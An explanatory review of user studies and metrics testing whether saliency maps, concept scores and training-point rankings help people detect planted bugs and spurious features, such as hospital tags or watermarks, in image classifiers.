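# Do explanations help people find model bugs and spurious correlations? The evidence from user studies

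## Model bugs, explanations and how the two are tested together

In machine learning, an explanation is information derived from a trained model to show people why the model behaves as it does. It may be a heat map over an image, a score for a concept such as "stripes", or a list of training examples. Developers and auditors use explanations to debug models, meaning to find out whether a model has learned something it should not have. Researchers test how well this works by planting a known defect in a model, showing people explanations of that model, and recording whether they find the defect.

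*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes the kind of case that such tests imitate. A hospital is about to deploy a finished neural network that detects knee arthritis in X-rays, and an engineer has to decide whether it is sound. The network scores well, but it relies on a hospital tag in the images, and nobody has told the engineer about the tag.

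Her obvious first step is to measure accuracy on X-rays the network has not seen. If these come from the same hospitals as the training data, they carry the same tags, and the tags predict arthritis as well as they did in training. A network that relies on the tags will therefore pass this test.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, documented a real case of this. They trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of images showed pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. On a pooled test set of new images from the same two places, the network reached an AUC of 0.931. (The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing.) On images from a third hospital system, in Indiana, it reached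 0.815. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test set. A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images, partly from metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the frame.

Zech and colleagues then built five training sets that differed only in how far apart the pneumonia rates were at the two hospitals. With equal rates, the network scored 0.739 on images from those two hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. With nearly all the pneumonia at Mount Sinai, it scored 0.899 on the two hospitals and 0.641 on Indiana. Across all five sets, the Indiana score fell as the score on the two hospitals rose.

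Testing on data from another hospital catches this sort of defect, if the engineer can get that data. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that their models lost half of their predictive performance in such a test. But some misleading cues are present at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so X-rays of collapsed lungs often contain drains. A network that relies on the drain may do well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients in the emergency department. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite an earlier network with an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. They also found signs of shortcuts in MedCLIP, a medical model that learns from images and text, although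 its gap was much smaller (0.840 with drains and 0.812 without).

Splitting the test set by drain exposes the problem, but somebody has to suspect drains first and then label them. Those labels can be wrong. Pedersen and colleagues inspected five images for labelling errors and found visible drains in three that were marked as drain-free. Nor can an engineer rely on a list of suspects, because some cues are too subtle for people to see. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) mentions such cues in medical images, along with known shortcuts such as scanner manufacturer, skin markings and laterality labels. Explanations are appealing because they are meant to show what a model uses without anyone having to guess it first.

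### What counts as a bug

Machine learning researchers have used the word "bug" in several ways. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, found that some meant programming errors and others meant especially damaging or inexplicable mistakes on test data. They adopted the definition from Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, that a bug is a defect in the training data, the model's parameters or the test input that makes a model predict wrongly or learn an association that causes errors. Most of the work on planted defects also fits this definition.

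The 2020 paper classifies bugs by where the defect occurs. Training searches for parameters θ that make a loss L(X, Y; θ) small on the training inputs X and their labels Y. The trained model then computes a prediction f_θ(x) for a new input x.

Data contamination is a defect in the training inputs (X) or labels (Y). It includes wrong labels and spurious features. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. Adebayo and colleagues placed every bird in a training set against the sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The resulting network could tell sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy in pictures that contained no animal. The engineer's hospital tag is a bug of this kind. Someone who knows the field has to judge whether a feature is spurious, because nothing in the data marks a tag as irrelevant to arthritis.

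Model contamination is a defect in the model's parameters, θ. For example, a coding error might reset some of the network's weights to their starting values after training. Test-time contamination is a defect in the input, x. Someone might give a dog-breed classifier a picture of a breed that was not in its training images, or prepare the pictures differently from the training images.

Some of these bugs are easier to see than others. A network with reset weights gets labels wrong immediately, while a network that relies on a tag gets most of them right as long as the tags keep appearing. The scheme's inventors acknowledge that it covers only ordinary supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, and that it may not capture a failure with several causes.

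### Three kinds of explanation

Most explanations in these studies are post hoc, meaning people compute them for a finished model without changing it. They differ in what the user has to do.

A feature attribution scores each part of an input by its relevance to one output. The user supplies an image, picks the output to explain, and sees a heat map (or saliency map) of the scores. In the simplest version, the score of pixel i is |∂F_k/∂x_i|, which measures how fast the model's output for class k changes as that pixel changes. SmoothGrad, a common refinement, averages these maps over noisy copies of the image. Other methods, such as LIME and SHAP, fit a simple model to the network's behaviour near the input and take the scores from that simple model.

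The warning sign is a heatmap that highlights the tag instead of the joint. To see it, the engineer has to choose an X-ray that has the tag and request the map for the class associated with the tag. If she picks only untagged X-rays, she will get a warning only if their maps look odd in some other way. She also has to check the images one by one, because each map describes a single prediction.

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) presents TCAV, the usual example of concept activation. TCAV explains a whole class in terms of a concept the user chooses. The user collects pictures that show the concept, here X-rays with hospital tags, and a set of random pictures for contrast. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by the activity they produce inside the network, and the direction perpendicular to its boundary, v, represents the concept.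 The TCAV score is the fraction of a class's images for which a small step along v raises the model's score for that class. Kim and colleagues used only 30 concept pictures from a search engine in some experiments, whereas the 2022 study of bone X-rays used 325 images per concept, with a radiologist's annotations.

The user sees one score between 0 and 1 for each concept. Even a meaningless collection of pictures yields some direction v, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. If "hospital tag" gets a high and stable score for the arthritis class, the engineer has reason to suspect that the model relies on the tag. But she gets no score for a concept she did not think to test.

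Newer methods rank a whole set of concepts together. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026), researchers asked a model to tell normal from abnormal chest X-rays, and one of the top concepts was "wiring". The images behind it showed pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads. A person still had to open those images and realise the wires meant that a doctor had already suspected disease, not that the patient had it.

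Training-point ranking turns from the input to the training data. The user supplies a test input and sees the training examples with most influence on the model's prediction for it. In principle one could delete a training example, retrain, and measure the change, but doing so for every example would take far too long. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from statistics. They estimate how the loss on a test input z_test would change if a training example z had slightly more weight:

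−∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The derivation assumes a strictly convex loss, which deep networks do not have. Koh and Liang still found the estimates useful. As a precaution, Adebayo and colleagues (2022) computed influence on a simpler model trained to imitate the network.

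For the engineer, the warning sign would be a tagged X-ray whose most influential training examples are all tagged too. This is easy to miss because, if only arthritis images carry the tag in training, those examples are all arthritis images too, which is what she would expect from a sound model.

### The shape of the experiments

Nobody knows for certain what an ordinary model has learned, so experimenters can't score a participant's judgment of whether it has a bug. They solve this by planting a bug themselves. For example, they might paste a tag onto the training images of one class, train a network on the altered set, and confirm that adding the tag to a clean image changes the prediction. They also train a normal network, because otherwise a participant who rejected every model would get a perfect score.

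In a 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers at an imaginary company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw pictures of four dog breeds at a time, with the model's predictions and heat maps. They rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, and gave a reason. The reasons matter because people can correctly reject a model without using the explanation. For example, if a network with reset weights labels a beagle as a pug, anyone who knows dogs can reject it without looking at the heat map.

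The 2022 study, with 200 participants, compared three kinds of explanation (SmoothGrad heat maps, TCAV scores and training-point rankings) with a control condition that showed only predictions. If people with explanations reject the defective model no more often than people without them, the explanations have not helped. The experimenters also told a randomly chosen group about possible spurious features, but not the rest. This makes it possible to test whether explanations help people discover a problem or only confirm one they already suspect.

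### From a faithful explanation to a correct decision

An explanation helps the engineer only if it reflects the model, she notices what it shows, and she makes the right decision because of it. It is easy to show that one of these conditions holds and assume the other two.

An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model produced its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. A program trained to write human-sounding reasons for another model's outputs may give highly plausible explanations, with no guarantee that they are faithful.

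Faithfulness is also hard to measure. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that accepted measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. For example, an X-ray might have two tags, either of which is enough to trigger the prediction, and a heat map might mark only one of them. The map passes a test of sufficiency because erasing everything except the marked tag leaves the prediction unchanged, but it fails a test of comprehensiveness because erasing only the marked tag also leaves the prediction unchanged. Experimenters who plant a defect avoid some of this trouble, because they know at least one thing that a faithful explanation should show.

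To notice a bug from an explanation, a person needs some idea of what a sound model's explanation would look like. Medical software often shows a heat map beside each prediction on the assumption that readers will notice when the model relies on the wrong part of the image. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) tested this without readers, by calculating how strongly each map concentrated on the chest. At the training hospital, this measure separated correct alarms from false ones about as well as chance (0.484 and 0.524 for the two networks, where 0.5 is chance), while the models' confidence did better (0.646 and 0.660). Even a perfectly attentive reader would have gained little from looking for heat outside the chest. But this result concerns individual errors. An engineer checking whether a network relies on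 a tag in the image has a different task, because such a network can be right about most patients.

People can also notice a problem and fail to act on it. In the 2020 study, most participants who saw the model with the spurious background said that the heat map did not highlight the part of the image they expected, yet as a group they did not clearly reject the model.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) offers a way to measure this last step. It compares the best decisions possible with the available information against the decisions people actually make with and without the explanation. An explanation computed from an input and a prediction adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both and knows how they relate to the truth. If it helps real people, it does so by drawing out something they would have overlooked. In a small audit exercise, a language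 model standing in for a person judged whether another model's training data had included toxic comments, using features of that model's internal activity. Three features held nearly all the information needed, but even five raised the judge's accuracy by only 4 percentage points.

Better decisions do not prove that an explanation was faithful. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews and found that heat maps over the text had raised people's accuracy by about 10 percentage points, while maps that highlighted random words had raised it by about 7.

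## Planting a bug and checking that the explanation shows it

Before experimenters recruit anyone, they have to put the bug into the training data, prove that the trained model learned it, and check that the explanation shows it. The last two steps are easy to skip. If participants miss a bug that the model never learned or the explanation never showed, their failure isn't evidence that people can't use explanations to find bugs.

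### Contaminating the training data

One way to plant a bug is to change the pictures and leave the labels alone. For their 2020 bird-and-dog network, Adebayo and colleagues took about 5,000 pictures of each animal from collections that include outlines of the animals. They used the outlines to swap in the sky and bamboo backgrounds. For their user study, they prepared pictures of ten dog breeds and ten backgrounds, including snow, a canyon and an empty room.

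In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues defined this step as a function, SCF(x, y, c), that adds a spurious feature c to an image x with label y. Their main dataset had 12,282 training X-rays of hands, which a network sorts into five stages of bone age, from infancy to after puberty. The function added one of three features to the pre-puberty images: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blur over the background. People can easily see the tag and the stripes, but not the blur. Each feature covers a known region of the image, so the experimenters know what a correct heat map should look like.

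The other way to plant a bug is to change the labels and leave the pictures alone. In the 2020 study, the experimenters flipped 10% of the training labels, so some birds were labeled as dogs and some dogs as birds. The resulting network classified 88% of test images correctly, compared with 94% for a network trained on correct labels.

In the background and tag experiments, the planted feature always matches the class. Real shortcuts usually have exceptions. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) put a translucent watermark on 80% of their dog pictures and 20% of their cat pictures. They also made a set with no watermarks and a balanced set with the watermark on half of each class. The watermark is just as conspicuous in the balanced set, but it carries no information about the animal.

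### Proving that the model uses the feature

A network doesn't have to use a planted feature, since the animal itself may be easier to recognise. In the 2020 check described earlier, the network told sky from bamboo in pictures without animals, so the background alone is enough for a prediction. The check doesn't show what the network predicts when the background suggests one animal and the picture contains another.

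The spurious score from the 2022 study tests that conflict directly. Write f(x) for the class the network predicts for image x, and j for the class that carries the feature c in training. The score is

SC(c, j) = P[ f(SCF(x, y, c)) = j | f(x) ≠ j ]

The metric is how often adding the feature to an image changes the network's prediction to class j, counting only images that lacked the feature and that the network did not already assign to j.

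Suppose the experimenters have 250 untagged X-rays and the network predicts "pre-puberty" for 50 of them. They exclude those 50, because adding a tag could not move them into a class they are already in. They paste the tag onto the other 200, and the network now predicts "pre-puberty" for 178. The score is 178/200 = 0.89. If the tag moved some of the remaining 22 into another wrong class, those would not count toward the score.

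Adebayo and colleagues called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85 on one of the planted features, so this network qualifies. They called a network normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three features. With 200 eligible images, a normal network's prediction could change on at most 19.

These thresholds make the comparison clear, but they exclude networks in between. A network that scores 0.5 follows the tag half the time, which would be dangerous in a hospital, yet it belongs to neither group. The experiments therefore cover only the most blatant cases. Also, "normal" only means free of the three planted features. The network may have learned some other spurious feature from the original X-rays, and a participant who noticed it and rejected the model would be counted as raising a false alarm.

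Clark and colleagues instead used test performance to show that their network relied on the watermark. The network trained with the 80/20 watermark reached an AUC of 0.923 on test pictures with the same pattern. Its AUC fell to 0.790 when watermarks were equally common on cats and dogs, and to 0.863 when there were none. The network trained on the balanced set stayed between 0.886 and 0.892 on all three test sets. This check shows directly that the shortcut does harm, but not which predictions the watermark changed.

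### Comparing the map with the right answer

Once the experimenters have a defective network, they can test the explanation before anyone sees it. Both studies by Adebayo's group use the structural similarity index (SSIM) to compare heat maps. SSIM measures how alike two pictures look and equals 1 when they are identical. As a rough guide, the 2022 study treats 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and anything above 0.75 as high.

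In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of 15 attribution methods with two versions of the correct map. The first puts all the relevance on the background and none on the animal. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against it, and the other two scored below 0.08. The second weights the first by the map the same method gives for the background alone. All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against this version.

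They concluded that the maps do reveal the background bug, and for most methods that seems right. But the second comparison is lenient because it judges each method partly against its own output. A method gets a high score if its map of the background hardly changes when an animal appears. VarGrad, a variant of SmoothGrad, had the best score on the second comparison (0.98) and almost the worst on the first (0.075).

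The heat maps did not clearly reveal wrong labels, however. The experimenters compared heat maps of the same training picture from two networks, one trained on it with the correct label and the other with a wrong label. The similarity between the two maps was 0.73 to 0.99, depending on the explanation method. This makes sense if a heat map mainly shows which part of the picture the network relies on, since the dog is in the same place whatever its label.

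Nobody could therefore be expected to spot the flipped labels from these maps, so the maps are very unlikely to have been the reason participants in the 54-person study rejected the model with flipped labels. Ranking training examples by their influence on their own loss looked more promising in a small trial. On average, the experimenters had to check 11% of the training set to find a mislabelled example, compared with about half if they had checked in random order.

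### Three measures for spurious features

A good match with the right answer isn't enough, because a map might mark the tag whether or not the network uses it. To catch this, Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps of defective and normal networks. Write E_bad(x) and E_ok(x) for the maps that the two networks give for image x, g for an ideal map that marks only the planted feature, and S for similarity. The measures are:

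- **Known-signal measure (K-SSD):** S(E_bad(x with feature), g). A high value is good, because the map of the defective network marks the feature.
- **Cause-for-concern measure (CCM):** S(E_bad(x without feature), E_ok(x without feature)). A high value is bad. If the two networks give the same maps for ordinary images, those maps can't warn anyone.
- **False-alarm measure (FAM):** S(E_ok(x with feature), E_bad(x with feature)). A high value is bad, because the normal network's map looks like the defective one's.

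FAM-GT, a variant of the last measure, compares the normal network's map with the ideal map g. A high value means the normal network's map marks a feature the network ignores.

These are the values for the bone-age task, averaged over five networks of each kind:

| Feature and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, K-SSD | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
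| Tag, CCM | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, FAM | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag, FAM-GT | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur, K-SSD | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, CCM | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, FAM | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The known-signal values are the easiest to interpret. The heat maps show the tag fairly well but hardly show the blur. Participants who get maps from a network that relies on the blur therefore have almost nothing to find, so if they fail, it is because of the maps. A study that pooled the results for the tag and the blur would confuse this with participants overlooking a signal that the maps did show.

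The cause-for-concern values are harder to reconcile with Adebayo and colleagues' conclusion that the maps give no sign of an unknown tag. Three of the four methods scored 0.35 to 0.39, which counts as weak similarity in the paper's own guide, so the defective network's maps of ordinary X-rays looked quite different from the normal network's. Only Guided Backprop, at 0.75, gave nearly the same maps for both networks. The values for blur are lower still (0.24 to 0.29), so by this measure a network that relies on blur should be easier to detect from ordinary images than one that relies on a tag.

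Their conclusion may well be right anyway, for a reason the measure doesn't capture. The measure compares two networks, but a real auditor has only one. The engineer with the arthritis network has no sound version whose maps she could use for comparison, because if she had one, she would deploy it instead. She has to recognise from a single map that something is wrong, and a low cause-for-concern value is no evidence that she could.

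It is also unclear whether the tag caused the difference. Two normal networks that start from different random weights might also give maps with a similarity of 0.37. The experimenters trained five networks of each kind, so they could have compared normal networks with each other, but they don't report that comparison. Without it, we can't tell from the cause-for-concern values whether the maps would warn an auditor.

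The false-alarm results are more damaging to heat maps. On tagged bone-age images, the plain gradient map had a similarity to the ideal map of 0.65 for the defective network and 0.56 for the normal network, which ignores the tag. On the dog-breed task, the normal network scored higher, with 0.76 compared to 0.71 for the defective one. An auditor who saw the tag highlighted on one of these maps would have learned very little about whether the network relied on it.

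The paper also notes that FAM is usually higher than CCM, and infers that the methods are more likely to give false alarms than useful warnings. That inference seems too strong, because the two measures use different images and neither counts alarms. Leaving out Guided Backprop, the similarity between the two networks' maps rose from 0.35–0.39 to 0.51–0.55 once the tag was in the picture. We would expect this if the maps react to the tag as an object, regardless of what the network does with it.

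A user study that uses such maps therefore also has to show participants the normal network's maps for tagged images. Otherwise, someone who rejects every model whose map highlights a tag will look like an excellent auditor because of the choice of images.

### Concept scores and training examples

TCAV scores and lists of training examples are not pictures, so Adebayo and colleagues used a statistical test (Kolmogorov–Smirnov, at the 0.05 level) to compare them between the defective and normal networks. The TCAV results differed between the two networks when the tag or the stripes were included as a concept. They did not differ for blur, even though the experimenters tested for it explicitly. There were no false alarms for the normal networks, which is a clear advantage over heat maps.

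They also looked only at the anatomical concepts that a radiologist would use, such as the wrist and finger joints. The scores for these concepts did not differ detectably between the defective and normal networks. This doesn't prove that there was no difference, but it suggests that an engineer who checks only concepts like these would see normal-looking results.

A method called ACE cuts images into segments automatically and treats the segments as concepts, so the user might not have to guess the concepts herself. When the experimenters tried this segmentation, it isolated the tag in only 25% of examples and did not work for stripes or blur.

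For training-point ranking, the researchers calculated what share of the most influential training images belonged to the same class as the test image. This share was higher in the defective networks, so the bug made the ranking look better. Tagged images did become more common among the top-ranked training images, but only when the test image was also tagged.

### Information that people may not be able to see

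Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, disputed both the measures and the conclusion. They made two sets of heat maps for a toy task, one designed to be ideal and the other pure noise. The two sets scored almost the same on both measures. On the known-signal measure, the ideal maps scored 1.000 and the noise scored 0.965. On the cause-for-concern measure, they scored 0.991 and 0.996.

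The bone-age values may still be meaningful, but a value of 0.65 has no fixed meaning because SSIM depends heavily on the images and how researchers prepare them. In the earlier study, two images of random noise had a similarity below 0.00023. Each experiment therefore needs its own noise baseline.

Cardozo and colleagues propose replacing the human user with a classifier. For each planted feature (a small square in the corner, a stripe, or noise over the whole picture), they trained 100 defective and 100 normal networks to recognise simple shapes. They then trained a classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind to tell, from an explanation alone, which kind of network had produced it. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 30 networks of each kind, and guessing would score 0.5.

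The idea comes from information theory. With equal numbers of both kinds, the lowest average loss that any classifier can reach, in bits, is

1 − D_JS(P_bad, P_ok)

P_bad and P_ok are the distributions of explanations from defective and normal networks, and D_JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart they are. If the distributions are identical, D_JS is 0 and the classifier can do no better than chance, with a loss of 1 bit. If they don't overlap at all, D_JS is 1 and the loss can fall to 0. Real classifiers don't reach this optimum, and a bad one can have an arbitrarily large loss, so the paper reports accuracy instead. Accuracy means the same thing for every kind of explanation, which makes it possible to compare heat maps with training examples.

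Every method beat guessing. On flat shapes, heat maps (Integrated Gradients) scored 0.72 to 0.83, training-point ranking 0.80 to 0.89 and a concept method 0.71 to 0.74. On pictures of three-dimensional shapes, heat maps scored 0.99 to 1.00, training-point ranking 0.68 to 0.87 and the concept method 0.57 to 0.72.

Surprisingly, on the three-dimensional shapes, the classifier could still identify the defective networks with 98% to 100% accuracy from heat maps of pictures that did not contain the planted feature or belong to the class associated with it. These are the ordinary pictures that an engineer who didn't suspect a bug would look at.

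This would contradict the 2022 study only if "unknown" meant the same thing in both papers, although the paper's subtitle presents it as a refutation.

 

The classifier was trained on 140 networks labeled as defective or not, and all the defective ones had the same planted feature. An engineer with one network and no suspected defect has no such training set, and to build one she would have to know which feature to plant.

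The perfect scores are also odd because, in the toy task, the ideal heat maps scored only 0.49 on the same type of ordinary picture, where by design they showed nothing. Real heat maps did far better than ideal ones, so the classifier must have used some trace other than a highlighted feature. Cardozo and colleagues accept that a person would see no obvious sign in these maps, and conclude that researchers should look for ways to extract the information.

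Their result does rule out one reason a user study might fail, which is that the explanations contained no information about the bug. If a classifier can separate the two kinds of network and people can't, the problem is the display or what people know to look for. Experimenters could run the classifier first to check whether the explanations contain that information.

### Maps that follow whatever stands out

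The false-alarm values from 2022 suggested that heat maps mark a tag simply because it is there. Clark and colleagues tested this with their three sets of cat and dog pictures. They divided the average importance of a pixel in the watermarked area by the average for the whole image. A value of 1 means that pixels in the watermarked area have average importance, and 2 means they have twice the average.

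If heat maps show what a network has learned, the ratio should be high for the network that uses the watermark as a clue and lower for the other two. These are the averages for cat pictures with a watermark:

| Method | Watermark is a clue to the class | Watermark equally common in both classes | No watermarks in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
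| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes relevance backwards through the network according to fixed rules. Every method assigned the watermark more importance in networks trained without watermarks than in the other networks. A simple edge-detection filter, which uses no network, scored 1.79 on the same pictures.

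Across all the networks, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio. Whether the watermark had helped predict the label in training explained only 2% to 3%. This second effect was in the expected direction and statistically reliable, but an auditor looking at individual maps would have little chance of noticing it.

In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues made the lightness of the whole picture the planted feature by darkening half of the animal pictures and brightening half of the vehicle pictures. The network's AUC fell from 0.968 to 0.643 when lightness no longer went with the class, which shows that it had learned to rely on lightness. But for every method except Deconvolution, the importance given to lightness depended mainly on how bright the test picture was, regardless of what the network had learned.

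They also reversed the numerical coding of the watermark pictures, so that 1 stood for the darkest value instead of the lightest. The networks learned just as well, but Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now assigned less importance to the watermarked area than to the same area without a watermark. The methods' formulas partly explain this. Integrated Gradients, for example, multiplies a gradient by the difference between the pixel and a baseline. When the baseline is zero, as it commonly is, a pixel with a value near zero gets little importance even if the network depends on it. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still assigned extra importance to the watermark, which is consistent with their being sensitive to edges.

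A map that highlights a harmless watermark may still be faithful, because the watermark can affect a network's predictions without being a shortcut. Networks that had never seen watermarks had an AUC of 0.898 on clean pictures but only 0.871 on the balanced pictures, which included watermarks. A network trained on the balanced set might also process the watermark in order to subtract it from the animal underneath. But the map doesn't show an engineer whether her network learned a shortcut, since a highlighted watermark could also mean that watermarks are new to the network or that it has learned to discount them.

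The 80/20 watermark is a weaker clue than a tag on every image of a class, and a network that depended on it completely might have produced a bigger difference between maps. The experiments also used only one type of small network, default settings and absolute importance values, which discard the direction of an effect. Still, the main finding is consistent with the false-alarm values from 2022, which came from other networks and mostly other attribution methods.

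In user studies, a conspicuous planted feature therefore makes heat maps seem more useful than they are. Participants may see a bright tag highlighted and correctly reject the defective model, although the map would have looked much the same for a sound one. Clark and colleagues recommend planting features that blend into the picture. Their balanced set also suggests a better control than a network trained without the feature. If the control network is trained on images in which the tag appears equally often in every class, participants have to work out whether a network uses the tag or was merely trained on images containing it.

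## Choosing participants, comparison groups and measures of detection

Once experimenters have a defective network and a suitable control network, they must decide who will examine them, what those people will know beforehand, and what will count as finding the bug. Differences in these choices can lead two studies of the same models and explanations to different conclusions.

Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, sort earlier experiments into four tasks:

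| Task | What participants get | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Identify and trust | Predictions and explanations from one model with a bug | They identify the wrong reasons behind its predictions and judge whether to trust it |
| Compare models | Explanations from two models with similar scores, only one of which has a bug | They prefer the model without the bug |
| Identify and improve | Predictions and explanations from a model with a bug, and a way to correct it | The model does better on test data afterwards |
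| Data contamination | Training data with a bug in some of the examples, such as flipped labels | They uncover those examples, and relabelling them improves the model |

The engineer with the arthritis network faces the first task. In the last two tasks, experimenters can measure success by retraining and testing the model, but the result depends on both the person and the repair method.

### Lay people or practitioners

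Idahl and colleagues take the model's developer as the user, since engineers and scientists do most of the debugging with explanations. But developers are hard to recruit in large numbers, and a small study can easily miss a modest effect. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues (2025) calculated that they needed at least 330 people judging 40 images each for an 82% chance of detecting a small-to-medium effect. They recruited members of the public through Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in studies.

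Lay participants need a task they understand. In both user studies by Adebayo's group, people judged dog-breed classifiers, although the group's 2022 measurements also covered X-rays. Anyone can see that a classifier should rely on the dog and not on the canyon behind it, but few people know which parts of a hand X-ray show age. Judging a dog-breed classifier is probably easier than the hospital engineer's task, because she may not know what a sound network's heat map of a knee looks like.

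Recruiting a mix of people with and without machine-learning experience is a compromise. About half of the participants that Adebayo and colleagues recruited in 2022 had trained a machine-learning model, and 74% had interacted with one. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues asked participants to rate their own expertise in machine learning and checked the ratings with three questions. Data on experience let experimenters see whether experienced people do better, although each subgroup is smaller than the whole group.

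### Telling participants what to look for

The 2022 study randomly assigned participants to be told or not told about possible spurious features. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) compared the same people before and after they learned about a defect. Its 350 participants predicted whether loan applicants would repay on time, with help from a model that the experimenters had biased against women. Some participants saw each applicant's gender. Others saw the applicant's university instead, and the model rated applicants from women's colleges lower. Everyone judged ten applicants, learned that the model favoured men, and then judged ten more.

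This design needs fewer people because each person serves as their own comparison. But by the second round everyone had also practised on ten applicants. No group did the second round without hearing about the bias, so we can't fully separate the effect of the information from the effect of practice. Random assignment avoids this problem.

People who are told about a defect know where to look, but they also think a defect is more likely. Someone who hears that networks sometimes rely on hospital tags may reject more models, including sound ones. The informed group therefore needs to judge sound models too.

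If experimenters ask a blinded participant whether the model relied on a tag, the participant is no longer blinded. An open question such as "Did you notice anything unusual?" avoids this, but people who did notice something may not mention it.

*Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) tested that question in another field. Participants judged which arm of a briefly flashed cross was longer, and on the fourth trial a red line also appeared. Afterwards, 28.6% said they had noticed nothing unusual. When these people were asked which side the line had been on, 63.6% answered correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In another experiment, 7% of people shown no extra object reported something unusual, compared with 71% of those shown one. Overall, people were reluctant to say they had noticed something.

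A flash of a fifth of a second is very different from studying a heat map at leisure, so these numbers don't carry over to model debugging, but the design does. Experimenters can ask blinded participants the open question first, then ask them to choose the defect from a list. They can also ask people who saw only a sound model the same questions, to learn how often people report a defect that isn't there. They can test each person this way only once, because anyone who has seen the list is no longer blinded.

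### Comparison groups

A control group that sees only predictions shows how much people can detect without an explanation. This matters most when the bug is visible in the data. Idahl and colleagues describe a planted defect in which every positive film review contains the stray word "text" and every negative one the word "video". The insertions break the grammar, so a careful reader may spot them without a heat map. Some user studies lack this control group, so they can't measure what the explanations added.

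A study can also include a group that sees fake explanations. In the hotel-review experiment described earlier, the heat maps look useful when compared with the control group, but they raised accuracy only about 3 percentage points more than random highlighting did. The 95% intervals for the two effects overlap (7 to 13 points for real maps, 3 to 10 for random ones). Perhaps any highlighting makes people read more carefully.

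The sound model lets experimenters measure false alarms. Ideally, every group judges both sound and flawed models, so that experimenters can compare false alarms with and without explanations. If only the explanation group sees a sound model, experimenters can't tell whether the explanations caused the false alarms.

### One model or two

People who judge a single model each have to decide how much evidence is enough to reject it, so a cautious person and a relaxed person may see the same thing in a heat map and give different answers. This difference mostly disappears when people have to choose between two models. Picking at random is then right 50% of the time.

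Idahl and colleagues specify that the two models participants choose between should have similar scores on validation data, because otherwise participants could pick the better one from its predictions. Even with equal scores, a participant might prefer a model because its heat maps look tidier, so it helps to ask participants why they chose a model.

Comparing two models is a good way to test whether people can see a difference between the explanations, but it gives them a sound model to look at, which a real auditor seldom has. Someone who picks the better of two models might have approved the defective one if they had seen it alone. Preferring a model also doesn't show that it is good enough to use. The comparison is therefore a poor test of whether people would stop a bad release.

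### What the answers measure

Both studies by Adebayo's group used a recommendation rating from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Of the usual measures, this is the closest to the engineer's decision. But the rating reflects both what people think of the model and how much risk they are willing to take, and people can give a low rating for reasons unrelated to the bug.

Experimenters who count rejections on a rating scale also have to decide whether the midpoint counts as one. Goyal and colleagues, who used a five-point scale for loan predictions, counted "neutral" as agreement with the model. Trying each possible cut-off is safer because it shows whether the conclusion changes.

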